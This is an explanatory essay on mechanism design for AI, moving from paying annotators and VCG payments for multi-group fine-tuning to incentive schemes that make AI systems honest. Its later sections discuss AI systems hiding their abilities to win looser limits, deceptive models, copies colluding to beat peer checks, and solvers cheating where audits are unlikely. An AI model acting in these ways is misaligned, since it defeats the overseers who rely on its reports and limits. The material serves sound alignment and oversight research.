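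They also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the full dataset. On new comparisons, training on amounts and training on clicks ranked the preferred response first about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When the researchers weighted each comparison by its stated amount, the scores were 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on amounts did worse where the responses differed mainly in style. The method is meant to do better on strong preferences at the expense of weaker ones, and these results fit that aim, but the differences are small and the paper gives no significance tests for them. A simulation showed a larger gain, about 50% in average reward, but there the researchers supplied the exact strength of every preference.

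The annotators' amounts were noisier than that. On a small set of shared items, agreement between annotators was about 67%. They also earned bonuses for agreement, which gave them a reason to state a typical amount even when they felt more strongly.

The main weakness is that nobody paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which hypothetical and real amounts were not very different. That is reassuring about annotators with no stake in the result, but an annotator who campaigns for rent caps could write $500 beside her preferred answer without having to pay it.

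Researchers can also estimate the strength of a preference without asking for an amount. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) infer it from signals such as how long annotators take to answer and how often they agree with each other. They acknowledge that these signals are noisy and can reflect other things. Annotators could also click faster if they learned that fast clicks counted for more.

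### Making the honest price the best one

*Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, 1964) describes a procedure that gives people a reason to state what something is worth to them. Suppose a chatbot gives Maya a short answer about her lease and offers a fuller one, which is worth $4 to her. A common version has three steps.

1. Maya states the highest price she would pay.
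2. A computer draws a price at random, here between $0 and $10.
3. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she pays the drawn price and gets the fuller answer. Otherwise she pays nothing and keeps the short one.

Her statement determines whether she buys, but not what she pays. If she says $6 instead of $4, it makes a difference only when the computer draws a price between $4 and $6, and then she pays more than the answer is worth to her. If she says $2, it makes a difference only when the price falls between $2 and $4, and then she misses a bargain. Her average gain from stating b dollars is

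(4b − b²/2)/10,

which is 80 cents at $4 and 60 cents at either $2 or $6. If she had to pay the price she stated, she would do better to state less than $4.

Small errors cost little, as they do under the binarized scoring rule. If Maya says $5 instead of $4, her average gain falls by only 5 cents.

People also misunderstand the procedure. *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method* (Cason and Plott, 2012) tested it on a card that people could exchange for $2 in cash, so its value was known. In this version, participants owned the card and named the lowest price they would accept for it. The procedure failed to recover the $2 value, and the paper concluded that some participants had misunderstood the rules. Many seem to have thought they would receive the price they named, which would give them a reason to ask for more than $2. *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism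 in inexperienced subjects* (Bull, Courty and colleagues, 2019) broadly replicated the result.

If the procedure can misprice a card worth $2, a developer should be cautious about using it to price a language model's answers. A list of prices may be easier to understand. Maya would say yes or no to each of ten prices, and the computer would pick one and carry out her choice. She would still have to know what the fuller answer was worth before reading it.

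### Paying for the loss to others

If the highest rival bid replaces the random price, the procedure becomes a second-price auction. With bids of 2, 6, 4 and 1, the person who bid 6 wins and pays 4. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this to any choice that affects several parties. It picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each party for the loss it causes the others.

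Suppose three groups have to share one model. Group A values model X at 6, group B values model Y at 4, and group C values Y at 1. Each group values the other model at 0. X wins 6 to 5. Without A, the others would have had Y, worth a combined 5 to them, so A pays 5 and has a net gain of 1. B and C pay nothing, because X would still have won if either had been absent.

If B instead claims that Y is worth 6 to it, Y wins by 7 to 6. Without B, X would have won and given the others 6, whereas Y gives them only 1. B therefore pays 5 for something worth 4 to B. A can't gain by lying either. If it claimed 60, it would still pay 5, and if it claimed less than 5, it would lose the model it wanted.

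The general argument is short. After paying, a group is left with

its own value for the outcome + the others' reported value for it − the best total the others could have had without it.

The group can't change the last term. The first two add up to the total value of the outcome, which the mechanism maximises if the group is honest. Honesty is therefore best whatever the others report, which makes the mechanism strategyproof. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies when voters may rank outcomes in any order. Here everyone prefers to pay less, and each group weighs its payment against the value of the outcome.

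### Several groups train one model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies these payments to a provider that trains one language model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its size and a reward model, which gives how much each possible answer is worth to one of its members. The provider then maximises the sum of the groups' values, weighted by size, minus a penalty for differing from the starting model.

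Without payments, honesty is rarely a group's best strategy. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group values some answers more than others but gives them all a positive value, it can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite answer. If that value is already zero, the group can usually gain by lying in another way. Groups can also claim to be larger than they are.

A small example shows how the payment removes the gain. Groups A and B have one member each. A values answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0.5, and B values them the other way round. The starting model writes each answer half the time, and the KL penalty has a strength of 1. A considers claiming that Y is worth nothing to it.

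| | A is honest | A claims that Y is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model writes X | 50% | 62% |
| Value to A | 0.750 | 0.811 |
| Value to B | 0.750 | 0.689 |
| A's payment | 0.031 | 0.122 |
| What A has left | 0.719 | 0.689 |

The lie raises the model's value to A by 0.061 but raises A's payment by 0.092. The payment covers both B's loss and the change in the penalty for drift.

This works for any training rule that maximises a sum of values less such a penalty. It doesn't extend to rules whose objective isn't a sum, such as that of MaxMin-RLHF, which depends only on the worst-off group. Sun and colleagues give a general condition under which some payment can make a rule truthful, but they say it is complex to check.

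They also prove that the provider has little freedom in setting the payments. If small changes in reports lead to small changes in the model, as they do under the KL penalty, any two payment rules that make honest reporting the best strategy differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. The provider can add a fixed fee or give a fixed discount, but it can't charge less for exaggeration.

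The guarantee weakens gradually as errors grow. If the reward model the provider uses differs from the reported one by at most ε on every answer, a group of size w can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its rewards. For a group of 50 people and an error of 0.01, the gain is at most 1, while the best possible model would be worth up to 50 to the group. Such a small gain may not be worth the effort of working out how to misreport.

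To calculate a group's payment, the provider must know which model it would have trained without that group. With ten groups, this takes ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can look for the alternative model among checkpoints saved during the main run, which takes almost no extra computation but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it can stop each extra run early, which preserves the guarantee but may leave the provider owing money to a group.

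They tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, a language model from Meta. In one task, one group wanted a harmless assistant and the other a humorous one. In the other, the groups wanted different qualities in summaries of Reddit posts. To save computing, the researchers trained a model for each goal, blended the models in different proportions, and let the provider choose among the blends. They tried two lies a group could tell, overstating its size and exaggerating its disagreement with the other group. Both lies gave the group a model it liked better, but in every case the payment made honesty the better choice.

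The theorem already implied that honest groups would do best, since the groups were simulated and the payments followed its formula. We learn more from the finding that simple lies can shift a real language model enough to be worth telling. The simulations don't test whether people in charge of a hospital's budget would recognise that honesty is in their interest, and the experiments with the $2 card give some reason for doubt.

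### Does a payment measure need or wealth?

The most common objection to using willingness to pay is that it depends on what people can afford. A small clinic may offer less than a large hospital for a safety fix, even if the clinic's patients need it more. VCG payments can still lead both to report honestly what they would pay, but the outcome with the highest total willingness to pay may not do the most good.

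Whitfill and Slocum avoid part of this problem by dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. If Tom's amounts are all ten times Maya's, the two then count equally. This helps if Tom is merely richer, but it loses information if he cares ten times as much. They can defend this choice because they want to learn one set of priorities, the developer's, rather than balance the interests of different people.

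Sun and colleagues also put all reward models on a common scale, for example by giving every group's favourite answer a value of 1. A group can therefore report which answers it prefers and how strongly it prefers one to another, but not how much the whole matter is worth to it. Only its size can raise its influence. This is a problem if a unit of reward is worth more dollars to some groups than to others. If it is worth ten times as much to a hospital as the provider assumes, the hospital would do best to claim ten times its real size, up to the maximum allowed. Reported size would then act as a bid, and a rich hospital could afford to report a larger size.

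A developer could instead give everyone an equal budget of points. People would have to spend less on one improvement to spend more on another, so their choices would show their priorities without depending on wealth. But the argument for honesty assumes that people give up something of value when they spend, and points have no value outside the scheme, so a person nearing the end of it has no reason to save them.

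### Collusion, and annotators who expect a wage

VCG protects against a group that lies alone, but not against groups that collude. In the example with three groups, suppose B and C agree to claim 7 each for model Y. Y beats A's preferred model by 14 to 6. Y would have won with either claim alone, so neither group changed the result and neither pays anything. B could do the same without C's help by registering as two groups. *Aggregation* lists both collusion and fake identities among the mechanism's known weaknesses.

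The provider also can't simply return the money to the groups. Suppose it splits A's payment of 5 equally among all three. If B then claimed 4.9 instead of 4, it would still lose, but A's payment would rise to 5.9 and B's share would rise by 0.3.

Part of the objection is that charging hired annotators seems backwards, since they come to earn money. A company can solve this by paying each annotator a fixed fee large enough to cover any charge. Because the fee doesn't depend on her report, honest reporting remains her best strategy.

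A harder problem is that a real payment measures what the result is worth to the person who pays. An annotator who will never take a particular medicine might honestly offer nothing to correct an error in its dose. But if her job is to apply the designers' judgement, the company wants to know how serious the error would be for users, and her own willingness to pay is almost irrelevant. A hypothetical question may work better because she can imagine being the patient. In a large pool of annotators, she would also almost never change the outcome, so she would nearly always pay nothing and have little reason to think carefully about the amount she offers.

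### Where charging makes sense

The scheme is best suited to a few identifiable organisations that share a model and will use it themselves. Sun and colleagues have this setting in mind, with groups that share core values but differ in focus, and for which separate models would cost too much. Firms are used to paying for software, and what a firm would pay for a better model is closer to a business estimate than what a private person would pay to see her opinions reflected. A provider can check that two hospitals are separate institutions and ask for staff numbers. The contract can also forbid secret agreements, though the provider may struggle to detect them.

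Even then, groups may prefer to stay out. Sun and colleagues prove that an honest group never ends up worse off than it would be with no model at all. But in the example with answers X and Y, the groups' wishes cancel out, so each pays 0.031 for a model identical to the starting one. Both would be better off using the starting model for free. A fixed discount could keep them in, at the provider's expense.

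The case for charging is much weaker when a model serves the general public, because payments would let wealthy users buy influence over the answers everyone else receives. Similarly, charging hospitals can leave out patients' losses, because VCG charges each group only for the losses of other groups that report, and patients don't report. If every hospital wants a model that writes shorter discharge notes, none pays, even if patients understand them less well.

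## Can the same methods make an AI system honest?

The mechanisms described above pay or charge people, but they should work on any participant that responds to incentives. Training makes an AI system respond to rewards, so researchers have begun to apply the mechanisms to AI systems too. A developer would ask a model what it can do, or whether its answer is true, and set the rewards so that an honest reply earns the most.

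Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) offer a general theory of this in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, which they call preliminary. In their model, the developer knows neither the system's aims nor its abilities. The system acts as well as reports, and a truthful report is of little use if the system then does something harmful.

### Abilities that a system can hide but not fake

In this theory, a system's type is what it wants, believes, can do and can find out. A report is any behaviour before deployment that the developer responds to, such as a test score. For each possible report, the developer announces in advance a recommended way to act and a reward for each action the system might then take. The rewards can be numbers used in training, but they can also be permissions, since forbidding an action amounts to attaching an infinite penalty to it.

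An AI system can pass for a less able one, but not for a more able one. A system that knows Finnish can hide this by producing a poor translation, but no system can produce a good one without knowing the language.

This asymmetry could have made the revelation principle fail. Suppose there are a strong, a middling and a weak system, and a mechanism under which the middling system gains by passing for weak. The honest version of the mechanism gives the middling system the weak system's treatment when it reports truthfully. The strong system can then get that treatment too, by claiming to be middling. If it could not have passed for weak before, the honest version has created a new opportunity to lie, and the proof fails. Bergemann and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a system that can pass for middling can also pass for anything the middling system can pass for. This assumption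 is reasonable when systems can lie only by withholding evidence of ability. It also allows for two systems with different skills, neither of which can pass for the other.

The principle then holds, but the honest mechanism has to make it best for the system both to report its true type (honesty) and to follow the recommendation afterwards (obedience). These conditions have to be checked together, because a system can gain by combining a false report with disobedience. Suppose a developer lets systems that can make payments spend up to $100, and sets no limit for systems that can only draft emails, because they can't pay anyone. A system that can pay gains nothing by claiming to be a drafter if it then only drafts emails, but it gains a great deal if it then makes payments without the $100 limit. The developer can prevent this by forbidding payments after a report of "drafter", which doesn't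 restrict a real drafter.

If a plan of behaviour has finitely many types and actions, a computer can check fairly quickly whether rewards based on the report and the action could make a system both honest and obedient. Finding the best plan is much harder.

### When it helps to ask

Whether the developer gains by asking depends on how the system's aims and abilities are related. Bergemann and colleagues show this with a system that chooses a number a, such as the share of a budget to spend on a job. The right number, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the system will see it. The developer loses (a − θ)². The system loses (a − θ − b)², so it wants to overspend by its bias b. A system of ability c can't choose a number above c, and the developer can impose a cap that depends on the ability the system shows.

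Raising the cap slightly helps when the right number is above the cap, and hurts when the right number is below it and the system is already spending up to the cap. These effects balance when (1 − cap)² = b², so a developer who knew the type would set the cap at 1 − b, or leave the system at its own limit c if that is lower.

Suppose there are two equally likely systems, with abilities of 0.8 and 1. If the weaker one has a bias of 0.3 and the stronger one 0.1, the ideal caps are 0.7 and 0.9. The stronger system will show its full ability, because hiding it would bring a tighter cap. The weaker system would prefer the looser cap but can't show the ability needed to get it. The developer therefore does as well as if it had known each system's type.

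If the biases are reversed, the ideal limits are 0.8 for the weaker system and 0.7 for the more capable one, which would hide its ability to get the higher limit. The developer therefore can't enforce a cap that tightens as ability rises. Its best choice is a single cap of about 0.78 for both, which it could set without asking anything. Its average loss is then 0.033, compared with 0.032 if it knew the types and 0.041 with no cap, so in this example the cap reduces the loss much more than knowing the types would.

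The general result covers a continuous range of abilities. Screening does as well as full knowledge would if bias falls steadily with ability, but no better than a common cap if bias rises steadily. In mixed cases, the developer treats some systems of middling ability alike and relaxes the cap for the most able.

However, the developer has to know in advance how bias varies with ability. A developer who wrongly expects more capable systems to be less biased will give the loosest cap to the system that most needs a tight one. The theory assumes this relation is known and doesn't explain how anyone could learn it.

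### Making systems answer for each other

Peer prediction also applies to AI systems. Suppose two AI systems must decide whether to approve a payment that has a 50% chance of being genuine. If the payment is fraudulent, exactly one of them sees a warning sign, and if it is genuine, neither does. Both would rather approve the payment, but the developer wants them to approve it only if it is genuine.

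Each system reports whether it saw a sign. A system that saw nothing should put the chance that the other also saw nothing at two-thirds, and a system that saw a sign can be certain that the other saw nothing. The developer converts each report into the matching forecast of the other system's report and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. The developer also subtracts from the score whatever the system gains by approving, and forbids any action other than the one the two reports call for. If the other system is honest, honesty earns 2/9 of a point more on average than a lie, whatever the system saw.

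Bergemann and colleagues prove that such rewards can support any behaviour the systems are capable of, as long as no two types hold the same beliefs about the others. The developer has to know what each type believes and wants, and multiply the score until it outweighs anything a system could gain by lying. They assume that multiplying the score adds no expense, because points cost no money. If one type thinks a certain report has a 70% chance and another thinks 71%, the developer could have to multiply the score by 5,000 to outweigh a one-point gain from lying. Even a tiny error in those beliefs would then outweigh the reward.

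Coupled rewards use competition between two systems with opposite biases. The developer knows how the biases are related but not how large they are. The proposed rewards let a small disagreement remain, use it to estimate the biases, and offset them. Penalising disagreement alone would not work, because the systems could agree on any number, right or wrong. With biases of +0.2 and −0.2, each system would normally miss the right number by 0.2. Under one version of the rewards, each misses by 0.02, and the developer can make the error as small as it likes. But the smaller the error, the more the rewards depend on tiny differences. In the version with an error of 0.02, an accidental gap of 0.04 between the systems' answers looks the same as the full 0.4 difference between their biases.

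In the last of these designs, a weak overseer supervises a strong system. The overseer can see how biased the system is, perhaps by reading its reasoning, but it doesn't know the right action and has a bias of its own. The table shows the developer's average loss when the overseer's bias is 0.1.

| What the overseer may choose | Loss if the strong system's bias is 0.3 | Loss if the strong system is unbiased |
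|---|---|---|
| Approve the system or use a fixed action | 0.090 | 0 |
| Any set of permitted actions | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Any reward for each action | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| A reward from the designed menu | 0 | 0 |

Giving the overseer more freedom helps when the strong system is badly biased but hurts when it isn't, because the overseer uses that freedom to steer the system toward the overseer's own aims. The designed menu avoids this problem. It contains a reward schedule for each bias the overseer might report, which exactly cancels that bias. It also permits two absurd actions, such as spending 1.8 times the budget, with rewards that make them attractive to the system only if the overseer has misreported.

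If the true bias is 0.3 and the overseer reports 0.2, the system does exactly what the overseer wants 90% of the time and spends 1.8 the other 10%. This misreport raises the overseer's average loss from 0.010 to 0.056, so the overseer prefers to be honest. The developer needs to know only an upper limit on the overseer's bias.

An honest mistake by the overseer triggers the same penalty. If the overseer reads a bias of 0.3 as 0.25, it causes the absurd action in 5% of cases, and the developer's loss is about 0.036. If an overseer free to choose any reward made the same mistake, the loss would be only 0.023. The theory assumes that the overseer reads the bias perfectly, which is a strong assumption to make about the weaker system.

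### Training a language model by peer prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, put peer prediction into practice. Several models answer the same question, and a separate language model, the scorer, measures how far each answer helps it to predict the others. If Aₛ is the answer to be scored and Aₜ is another model's answer, the score is

ln P(Aₜ | Aₛ) − ln P(Aₜ),

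added up over the other answers and over all the scorers. P is the scorer's probability for the text. An answer that doubles the probability of another answer earns about 0.69, and one that halves it loses as much. Someone who has seen the trick in a physics problem can help you guess what others will write, including the mistakes they will make, whereas a made-up solution is a poor guide to anybody else's.

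By an earlier theorem restated for this setting, if all the models and scorers start with the same beliefs about how the answers relate to one another, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected score. Honesty here means that a model reports the answer it privately holds, so if every model holds the same misconception, they will all honestly report it.

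Models trained on different data won't share all their beliefs, so Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem, which shows that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when beliefs vary within limits and there are enough models and scorers. If the two limits in their formula add up to 5, a four-option multiple-choice question needs about 720 models and 720 scorers to keep the gain from lying below 0.5 with 95% probability. Their training experiment used four models and one scorer, so the theorem can't be used to support its results.

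The researchers first lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had four copies of the original model answer questions from a set covering 85 subjects, and told one copy to deceive. A scorer with only 135 million parameters ranked the answers, and the researchers trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. It regained most of the lost accuracy on questions held back from training. Using a language model as a judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

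This result is impressive for such a small scorer, but three of the four copies were honest, which favours a method that relies on peers. The same training had little effect on undamaged models, so the experiment shows that peer prediction can undo a deliberate fault, but not that it makes an ordinary model more truthful.

### Why a weaker scorer can do better

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separate honest from deceptive versions of the same model. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the models were over 100 times larger than the scorer.

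They explain this with a comparison to a jury. A juror who could solve the case alone hardly needs the informant's testimony, but one who couldn't has to rely on it, so good testimony helps her a great deal and a lie does more damage. This widens the gap between the scores of honest and deceptive informants.

The pattern has clear exceptions. In head-to-head comparisons, a scorer with 7 billion parameters favoured the honest answer 81% of the time when the models answering had only 1.5 billion. A scorer with 3 billion did so only 44% of the time, worse than chance, when the models answering had 7 billion. In a separate test of whether scores tracked correctness, the best scorer had 0.5 billion parameters, and one with 7 billion gave wrong answers higher scores on average than right ones. The researchers advise developers to try several scorers on questions with known answers, so the method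 depends more on ground truth than it first appears to.

The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.66 across scientific and technical subjects and 0.33 elsewhere, but close to zero for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Peer prediction is therefore least reliable on questions like the one about the rent cap, where a developer also has no answer key.

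### A game between a solver and an auditor

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) start from the economics of crime. Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. Later work added that the police need incentives too. In the AI version, a solver model answers questions, and an auditor model decides whether to send an answer for a resource-intensive check. The developer designs the rewards used to train both models.

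Let Ω be what the solver gains by giving a persuasive wrong answer, and let F be how much lower its reward is if an audit catches it. The auditor earns C for catching a wrong answer, loses L for a false alarm, and pays K for every audit. Each side is indifferent between its options when

share of honest answers = (C − K)/(C + L) and share of answers audited = Ω/F.

With Ω = 1, F = 4, C = 10, L = 2 and K = 1, the solver is honest 75% of the time and the auditor checks 25% of answers. Doubling the penalty F to 8 halves the auditing rate to 12.5% and leaves honesty at 75%. A harsher penalty deters the solver at first, but an auditor that finds fewer errors has less reason to look for them. To make the solver more honest in equilibrium, the developer has to change the auditor's rewards. Raising C, the reward for a catch, from 10 to 22 would increase honesty to 87.5%.

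The developer most wants a solver that is always honest without audits, but this outcome is not an equilibrium as long as Ω is positive. If the solver is always honest, the auditor stops checking, and then the solver gains by cheating. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use a controller that keeps changing the rewards. It picks from eight sets of rewards, measures the results by the developer's own standards, and returns more often to the sets that did well.

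An experiment with this method used a 7-billion-parameter coding model as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor could write a test that it expected the program to fail. Wrong programs fell from 62% of all responses to 29%, but stayed near 60% under fixed rewards and when the solver trained alone. On a separate set of problems, 57% of responses were wrong with this method, compared with 84% under one of the fixed-reward schemes.

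Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. On the separate problems, it completed fewer tasks than under that fixed scheme, and by the developer's standards it did worse than the untrained model. Each method had only one training run, so luck may account for some of the difference. Programs are also unusually easy to check, and the training rewards relied on tests of whether each one worked.

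### Does a model have preferences to work with?

All this assumes that rewards act on stable preferences. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that a system's preferences could be whatever its training has reinforced, or just a way of describing consistent choices. As evidence of consistency, they cite a 2023 study in which GPT's choices about dividing a budget often passed economists' standard tests, and a 2025 study in which larger models contradicted themselves less when choosing between pairs of outcomes. They accept that the preferences researchers measure can depend on the prompt, and suggest reading their results as holding for a given prompt. This seriously limits how the results can be used in practice, because a cap that suits a system's bias under one prompt may be wrong under another.

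If preferences are whatever training has reinforced, training a system on a reward would also change its preferences. The theory assumes that they stay the same, which is how a reward schedule can exactly cancel a bias of 0.3. After training, the developer would have to measure the bias again. Permissions avoid this problem because they limit what a system does regardless of its preferences.

The other two proposals assume less. Agarwal and colleagues say that a system has an incentive only in the sense that training makes a behaviour more likely. This is the weak sense of "strategic", in which a system pursues its reward without scheming to protect it, and it doesn't depend on whether models really want anything.

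### Does training reach the equilibrium?

Even if honesty is provably an equilibrium, training may not reach it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that training generally doesn't settle into the equilibrium of their game, and that there may be no setting of the models' weights that produces it. Their controller is meant to hold the two models near a good outcome that isn't an equilibrium. One way to test this would be to freeze the rewards once the solver is performing well, keep training, and see whether the wrong answers return.

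In the peer prediction experiment, the researchers collected and scored a set of answers, then trained on the resulting pairs, so the models didn't adjust to one another over many rounds. The damaged model moved in the right direction, which is what a developer mainly needs, but the experiment can't show where repeated training on fresh scores would lead.

### Copies of one model

Equilibrium theorems also consider changes in behaviour by one participant at a time. If the participants are copies of one model in training, an update changes all of them at once, so it can raise every copy's score through a joint change that no copy would gain from making alone. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes their answers easier to predict from one another.

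Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems don't cover collusion, and their tests give mixed results. With four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter scorer, a single deceptive copy lost out, but two or three came out ahead. With a 0.36-billion-parameter scorer, a copy generally scored better by being honest even when the other three were deceptive. The researchers also mixed models from different companies to check that the method wasn't just rewarding similarity, and again found that weaker scorers resisted deception better. The deceptive models in these tests weren't trying to coordinate.

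Coupled rewards fail with copies of the same AI system because the biases are inferred from disagreement. Two systems with the same bias agree with each other, so the rewards correct nothing and both systems overspend by the full amount. Bergemann and colleagues leave collusion to future work, since they require only that good behaviour be one of the possible equilibria. A developer who wants AI systems to check each other therefore has a reason to use systems with different origins.

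### Where nobody checks

In the off-switch game, a robot defers to a human because it is unsure what she wants. The solver, by contrast, is honest only because it may be audited, and the model predicts that it will take the gain Ω on any kind of question where the chance of an audit is zero.

Agarwal and colleagues propose random review to close this gap. A judge checks every answer the auditor flags, plus a random share of the rest that neither model can predict. Even if the auditor never flags anything, each of the solver's errors then has some chance of being found, but only a chance. With a perfect judge, a silent auditor and a review rate of 5%, the penalty has to be more than 20 times the solver's gain to deter it. If the judge is unreliable, or the auditor flags right answers more often than wrong ones, even a large penalty may not be enough.

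Random review also covers only the kinds of question that come up during training. For other kinds, the developer depends on the model's habits carrying over. Qiu and colleagues found that truthfulness improved on new questions from the same collection, all of which had checkable answers. When the problems changed, the coding model still declined to answer some, but it did so too often, because the rewards had produced a balance between answering and declining that suited easier problems. Neither experiment trained a model on questions with an answer key and then tested it on questions without one.
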